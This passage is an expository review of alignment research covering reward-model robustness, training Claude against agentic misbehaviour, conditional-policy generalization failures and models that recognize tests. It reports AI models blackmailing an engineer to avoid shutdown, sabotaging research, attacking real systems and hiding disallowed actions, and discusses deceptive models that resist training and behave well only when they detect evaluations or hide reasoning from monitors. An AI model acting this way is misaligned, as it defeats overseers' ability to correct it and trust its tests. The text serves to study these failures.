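Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of N answers from a language model, and GPT-4 judged the results. With N = 4, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's choice in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The larger N reduced the number of ties but left Crome's share of the decided cases at about two thirds. Its advantage might have been expected to grow, because a larger N gives a reward model more chances to pick an answer with some rare feature that it overrates.

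### CausalRM: the preference labels decide

In CausalRM, nobody names any attributes. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder then splits h into two parts, which Yang and colleagues call causal and non-causal, and training applies several pressures at once:

- The reward depends only on the causal part, which has to predict people's preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part carries about h.
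- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct h, so that neither becomes empty.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to remove whatever the adversary finds useful.

The division therefore depends on what predicts the preference labels. If longer answers won more often in the training data, length helps predict the labels, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction requirement then favours putting it in the causal part, so "causal" here means little more than "predictive in training". The method also uses no environment labels, so it has the problem that Lin and colleagues identified in pooled data.

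It worked better in practice than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. A rule that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right for 80% of the training pairs. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The table gives accuracy on new dialogues from the same source as the training data.

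| Reward model | Trained and tested without the phrase | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, although its objective rewarded using the phrase. The limit on information may explain part of this, since InfoRM has a similar limit and came second. The phrase is a stock opening, closer to the word "pine" in the film descriptions than to flattery, and a reward model that ignores it might still favour answers that agree with the user. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users rather than tell them the truth.

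The test for length is also indirect, because it compares solutions to different problems. Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average scores. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, while the other reward models scored long solutions markedly lower. But the training loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one problem does not change the loss. A cleaner test would be to lengthen a solution without changing its content and score both versions.

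When Yang and colleagues trained dialogue policies, another language model rated the CausalRM policy better than the standard one in 55% of cases and worse in 12%. Against GoalRM, the figures were 42% and 16%. Together with the mathematics results, this is reasonable evidence that CausalRM is a better reward model, but weaker evidence that it has found the causes of quality.

### Alignment training in varied situations

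A better reward model doesn't guarantee that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model, working as an agent with tools, sometimes used harmful means to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

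The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test, so Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept the transcripts in which the model declined the harmful option. They also tried a very different dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

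| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with better reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The model declined the harmful option in both versions, so only the explanations differed.

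The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. They also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, where training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. As in CoinRun without levels that tell the competing features apart, training on cases like the test could not separate a general rule against harm from a habit of refusing in this kind of story.

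The advantage of the advice data came from more than their unfamiliar setting. In the last step of preparation, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely lower than with no added data.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over to the tests, although neither was aimed at them. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but the model improved somewhat faster on the fictional tests. This experiment is the closest parallel to environment diversity because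 it varied something that should not affect the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the story gave it a different name, although the name should not matter either.

Kutasov and colleagues measured actions in a few fictional scenarios, scores on a broader audit and answers to questions about values. They infer that explaining principles works better than demonstrating behaviour alone. The data are also consistent with the model having learned to play a kinder character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that it had not fully taken on that character. None of these measurements directly shows a model's goal.

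In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible because some training data affect behaviour much more broadly than others, and the tests that show this cover only a small part of what the models do in use.

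### Policies that differ only outside training

In the fictional tests, it is hard to say what a model learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by building the possible policies into a small language model. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other, Bob, does the opposite. Each begins its answers with its name, so the researchers could see which one was active.

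Training began with 1,500 examples, half from each policy, and continued until the model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often. Reinforcement learning then used only questions with label A and rewarded correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The pattern also appeared in larger models, and when the two environments differed in the kind of question rather than the label.

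A simple model explains the result. Suppose the policies themselves are fixed and training changes only their weights w_i, which add up to one. Let r_i be the average training reward of policy i, and R the average over all policies. If w_i is proportional to exp(η_i), following the gradient of R changes η_i at the rate

w_i·(r_i − R).

Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies earn the highest reward r, the difference between their η's changes at the rate (w_i − w_j)·(r − R), so if one starts with more weight, its lead grows. A policy that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in training earn the same reward in training, so in this model reinforcement learning favours whichever was more common at the start.

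An experiment with dates fits this prediction. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions with years and built three policies into the model, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial examples. Training on questions from 2025 rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, but the 2025 policy was more common at the start, and it rose to 81%. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. Regularly retraining a model on recent tasks can therefore fix each failure only after it has appeared.

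More training environments did not help in a version with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answers under exactly three labels. After training on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of questions correctly under those labels and none under B, C and E. But the 20 policies did not include one that answers under all six labels. Such a policy would have tied with the chosen one in training, and the initial weights would have affected the result.

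Barzdukas and colleagues wanted to illustrate how a deceptive model might resist training, but they measured only accuracy and which policy was active. Their small models did not need to plan or have a hidden goal. The experiments prove that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are in models that nobody built to fail.

### Models that recognize tests

The labels in these experiments are artificial, but a capable language model may notice on its own that a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

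Invariance across tests is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model can recognize tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it never recognized tests, it would have about one chance in a million of passing 20 of them. If it recognizes 95% of tests, it passes each one with probability 0.975 and all 20 with probability 0.6. Passing all 20 therefore raises the odds that a model is good everywhere, rather than like this one, by a factor of only about 1.7. Varying the topic, tools and characters adds little evidence if the model still recognizes the tests.

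A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Even if suspicion does make it behave well, it would behave just as well in real use if it suspected a test equally often there. Tests become misleading when the model suspects a test more often during tests than in real use and this suspicion changes its behaviour. To check for this, researchers have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same, or observe the model in real use.

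Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have recognized it from reading about it. The models could still have noticed that the story was artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing clues about the date from prompts, which would make it harder for a model to tell old tasks from new ones.

A model's written reasoning may show that it suspects a test. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a transcript that never mentions testing is now weaker evidence that the model believed the situation was real. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead.
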